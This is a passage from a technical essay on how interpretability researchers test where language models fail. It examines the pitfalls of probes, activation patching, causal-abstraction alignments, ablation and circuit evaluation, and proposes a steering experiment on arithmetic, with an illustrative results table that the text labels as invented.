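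Information is available in the relevant sense only if the rest of this particular model can use it in the form in which it is stored. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, each either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the answer is their product. A linear probe for the answer does no better than guessing, although a later MLP could compute the product easily. A probe may also succeed by using a direction that no later component reads. At the last layer, only the output step remains, so the 74% means that a different output matrix would have done better. At earlier layers, we need an intervention to find out what the rest of the model can do with a vector.

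### Patches that bring the answer with them

If a patch changes the model's answer from 2006 to 1971, the later layers can produce the right year from the patched state. The patch may have restored a step that had failed, or it may have supplied the year directly.

The patching tests of Karim and colleagues can't distinguish between these two explanations, because their clean and corrupted prompts have the same right answer, so the clean run's activations can contain "apple" itself. Copying the output of the best single attention layer recovered 18% of the lost margin in Qwen, 23% in Llama and 36% in Gemma.

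Patching is more informative when the *donor*, the run that supplies the activation, has a different answer from the run being patched. Suppose the donor question is about a book whose author was born in 1948. If the patched model answers 1971, Boyne's birth year, the patch restored a process that then worked on Boyne's book. If it answers 1948, the patch carried over the donor's answer. Back-patching can't distinguish these cases because its donor is a run on the same question.

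A patch can also put the model in a state that no ordinary input produces. It may insert a vector from a late layer into an early one, or raise a feature to ten times its normal strength, as in the bomb example. The model might then reach the right answer through a computation it never normally uses. To check for this, researchers can insert a random vector of the same length at the same place, vary the strength gradually, and see whether unrelated answers change.

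Patching a single direction within a vector looks more precise, but it can create an effect that neither of the direction's parts has. Let d and e be perpendicular directions of length 1. Direction d differs between two authors, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read e, but its value is zero for both authors. Suppose the value along d is 4 in the donor and 0 in the recipient, and the researcher patches the combined direction v = (d + e)/√2. The donor's value along v is 4/√2 and the recipient's is 0, so the patch adds

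(4/√2) v = 2d + 2e

The recipient now has a value of 2 along e, and the output changes. But d has no influence on the later layers and e contains nothing about the author, so the change wrongly suggests that the later layers get the author's identity from v. Patching d alone, and then e alone, would reveal the mistake, because neither patch would change the output.

Makelov and colleagues (2024) called such results interpretability illusions. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that some good explanations would count as illusions under the same definition. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports a related problem in a grammar task, where a learned linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

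### Matching any network to any algorithm

These disputes are part of a larger one about *causal abstraction*, a standard for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. For example, an algorithm might find a book's author from its title, then find the author's birth year. To test whether a network implements this algorithm, a researcher runs it on questions about two books and swaps the activations in the part thought to hold the author. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer each question with the other author's birth year. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

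The result depends on the *alignment*, which specifies the part of the network that holds each variable and how to translate that part's activations into the variable's values. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) states that claims about implementation are always relative to an alignment. Researchers usually restrict the translation to linear maps, though the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

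Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, the standard can't distinguish between algorithms for a task, because every one of them fits the network perfectly. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that the network solves the task, that every layer preserves all information about the input and can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. The result holds because the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. Roughly, it can recover the whole input from a layer, work out the algorithm's variable, make the swap and choose a hidden state that leads to the required output.

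Their experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. In one task, *indirect object identification*, the model must name who receives something. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is Juana. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models, which had learned nothing. The 410-million-parameter version began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

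A flexible enough map could therefore "find" Boyne in a model that never represents him. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on a kind of extreme overfitting and does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. This is only partly reassuring, because their own maps were accurate on test examples held out of training.

One defense of using only linear maps is that the restriction has caused few problems so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. But the grammar example shows that linear maps aren't always safe either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where the network represents each variable.

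In tests for composition failures, a sensible control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model. Only accuracy above that of the untrained copy would count as evidence. The researcher should also freeze the map before testing it on questions that are worded differently and written by other people.

### A routing explanation that failed

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't They Remember?*, tested whether models that take audio input were failing because they did not route information to the answer. In each test dialogue, the first spoken turn had one of ten background sounds, such as rain or a barking dog. After up to 16 turns, the model had to identify the sound in a written question with four options. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy was 70% when the question came straight after the sound and 56% when it came after 16 turns. On questions about what the speaker had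 said, accuracy fell less, from 92% to 84%.

A probe at the last token could still identify the sound. On 16-turn dialogues that the model got wrong, the probe was right 48% of the time in layer 25 of 28, compared with 10% for guessing. Probes for random labels stayed near 10%. The failures did not appear to come from the model paying too little attention to the first turn for the sound to properly reach the answer. At 16 turns, the model mostly gave the first turn more attention than the others, and its attention was no more spread out on failed trials than on successful ones.

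Xiao and colleagues then intervened on failed trials in two ways. They changed how much the last token attended to the first turn, and they replaced that token's vector in layer 25 with one from another dialogue.

| Change on failed trials, 16 turns | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the first turn | 15% | 16% |
| No attention to the user's other turns | 15% | 15% |
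| More attention to a random turn | 15% | 16% |
| Vector from a successful trial with the same sound | 13% | 75% |
| Vector from another failed trial with the same sound | 13% | 22% |
| Vector from a trial with a different sound | 13% | 17% |

The attention tests used 80 failed trials, so they could have missed a gain of several points, but not a gain of 60 points. They rule out the simple version of the routing explanation, in which the last token needs to attend more to the first turn, but not every routing failure. Each test changed only one layer and one position, whereas the probe's accuracy rose across layers 16 to 21, so the information may arrive through several layers together.

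Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the sound in a form that its last layers can't use, which would be a readout failure. The patch is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the successful donor came from a trial with the same sound and its vector could have delivered "rain" itself. The different-sound donor rules out a general benefit from disturbing the model, but it should fail whether the patch makes the model's own information usable or supplies the answer. It would be more useful to know how often the patched model named the donor's sound when that sound was among the options. If it usually did, the patch was transferring content.

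### What ablation leaves out

Setting a component to zero has an advantage over patching because it can't bring in an answer. If removing a component turns a wrong answer into a right one, the component was probably interfering. Karim and colleagues found a component that may interfere in this way in Gemma 2 2B, on questions about the first of several values. Removing one late attention head raised the correct value's score by 0.51 points relative to the competing value's, while removing another lowered it by 0.32. The first head seems to push the model towards the wrong value and the second away from it.

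Ablation shows less when it lowers accuracy, because removing almost any large part of a model does damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same number and type. They define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

Even a necessary circuit may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested six tasks, including addition and science questions, on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They built circuits either from attention heads and whole MLPs or from single neurons. The table gives typical results for one of their two methods of finding circuits. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's common circuit. The last column shows how much more accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit than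 when they removed other tasks' circuits.

| Parts of the circuit | Reuse across examples | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 89% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 4% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but served every task, while neuron circuits were specific to a task but changed from one example to the next. The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. Two methods applied to the same task produced component circuits that shared only 23% of their combined parts, while one of those methods produced circuits for different tasks that shared 56%. If a model fails when a researcher removes its "addition circuit", that is weak evidence of a module for addition. The researcher also has to check that the model can still do other tasks.

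A single circuit can also mix several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for one circuit using an equal mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. This circuit reproduced Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on each task about as well as a circuit found for that task alone, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. They also compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as different wordings, and each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. A circuit that explains the model's correct answers to one wording may therefore not be the one it uses when it fails on another.

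Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it preserves a model's correct answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 Small chooses the wrong name on fewer than 1% of indirect-object prompts. The researchers took four published or automatically found circuits and replaced all activations outside each circuit with averages. The circuits agreed with the model on 97 to 99.5% of its correct answers, but on only 11 to 42% of its errors.

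The published circuit failed to reproduce most of the model's errors, partly because it left out some of the attention heads involved. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of a head and a token position, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75% of the model's 225 errors, up from 14%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Adding random combinations instead reproduced 17 to 41% of the errors, and simply favouring the wrong name reproduced 20%.

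The team then traced how these heads cause mistakes. Some carry information about the object, such as the bone in "gave a bone to", to heads that normally stop the model from repeating the giver's name. When the team replaced only this information with what the word "snack" would have produced, the larger circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object, which is irrelevant to the answer, was therefore interfering with a mechanism that usually works, and the published circuit did not include this effect.

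Some of the gap comes from close scores rather than from causes of error that the circuits omit. Models often make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal scores, and a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can then reverse the choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers with similar score margins, several gaps on science questions shrank, but the gaps on the indirect-object task remained. On a task about Python documentation, one circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

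### Failures that do not form clear groups

Most of these tests use short, artificial prompts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked at failures on ordinary benchmarks, mainly with the small Qwen3-0.6B. For each failure, they took the first wrong token and a replacement that would have led to a correct answer. They traced the difference between the two tokens' scores to words in the prompt and to internal states. This method estimates how much each contributed without intervening on the model's computations.

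The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt, such as an instruction not to use commas. These labels are partly a matter of judgement. Before the two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on the pattern in only 39 to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained.

Tan and colleagues also looked for natural groups among 57 failures in instruction-following, coding and mathematics. The prompt's words alone did not explain 23 of the failures, and they sorted these by how support for the wrong token built up across the layers. This gave groups of 13, 3 and 7, but the groups did not match differences in where the support came from. With this mismatch and so few cases, they found no cleanly separate types of failure.

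The team did not test the distinction between gating, interference, chaining and readout failures, so this doesn't refute it. The analysis also treated each internal state as a whole and could have missed differences between neurons. But it gives no reason to expect each failure on a real benchmark to fit exactly one of these categories.

### Steering and a decisive experiment

Steering adds a vector or scales some components while the model runs. If the change is the same for every question, it contains no information about which answer a particular question needs. Any improvement then depends on what the model's own state contributes, so a fixed change gives better evidence than a patch from a run with the same answer. A fixed change can still favour common answers, push the model into an unusual state or help it build a new rule from information in the prompt. The RASTEER paper used a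 fixed change but did not test whether the same search could produce a skill that the model lacked.

A stronger experiment could use sums that a model reliably solves when they are written in digits but fails when they are written in words. Sums are a harder test than birth years because the prompt contains all the numbers, so a fixed change could in principle create the missing rule. With birth years, a fixed change would almost automatically fail to supply missing facts, since it can't contain hundreds of unknown dates.

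The experiment would have five steps:

1. Collect 1,000 failed sums in words and divide them into two sets with no pairs of numbers or totals in common.
2. Search for the best fixed change on the first set, for example by multiplying the output of up to ten attention heads by a single factor.
3. Freeze that change and test it on the second set.
4. Repeat the test with random heads from the same layers, adjusted to change the activations by the same amount, and with heads chosen by the same search after shuffling the correct answers.
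5. Run the whole search again, with equal effort, on a skill that the model lacks.

The missing skill should have answers in the same format and range. The remainder after multiplying two numbers and dividing by 97 would do, if the model fails at it in digits as well. That failure alone doesn't prove that the skill is missing, so researchers should first try the procedure on small models trained from scratch, some of which never saw the operation. Invented results that would strongly support a composition failure might look like this:

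| Fixed change | Tested on | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on failed sums | New failed sums | 4% | 60% |
| Random heads, same size of change | New failed sums | 4% | 6% |
| Chosen with shuffled answers | New failed sums | 4% | 5% |
| Chosen on remainders | New remainders | 2% | 3% |

If the last row rose to 40%, that would mean the search can build a skill, so the gain on sums would no longer show that the model already had one. If random heads worked as well as the chosen ones, the benefit would come from disturbing the model in general. The model should also still correctly answer the sums it already solved in words. Otherwise, the change may only replace one kind of error with another.

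The activations would then help to identify the kind of failure. If the numbers had already reached the last token but the arithmetic neurons became active only after the change, the fault was in a gate. If the numbers had not reached the last token and the chosen heads carry them there, the fault was in the chain. If the neurons already supported the right total before the change, the change must have helped that total reach the output or weakened competing answers.

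A failed search would be much less informative, because the model could still have a working rule for addition. The required change might differ for each sum or involve components that the search did not include.
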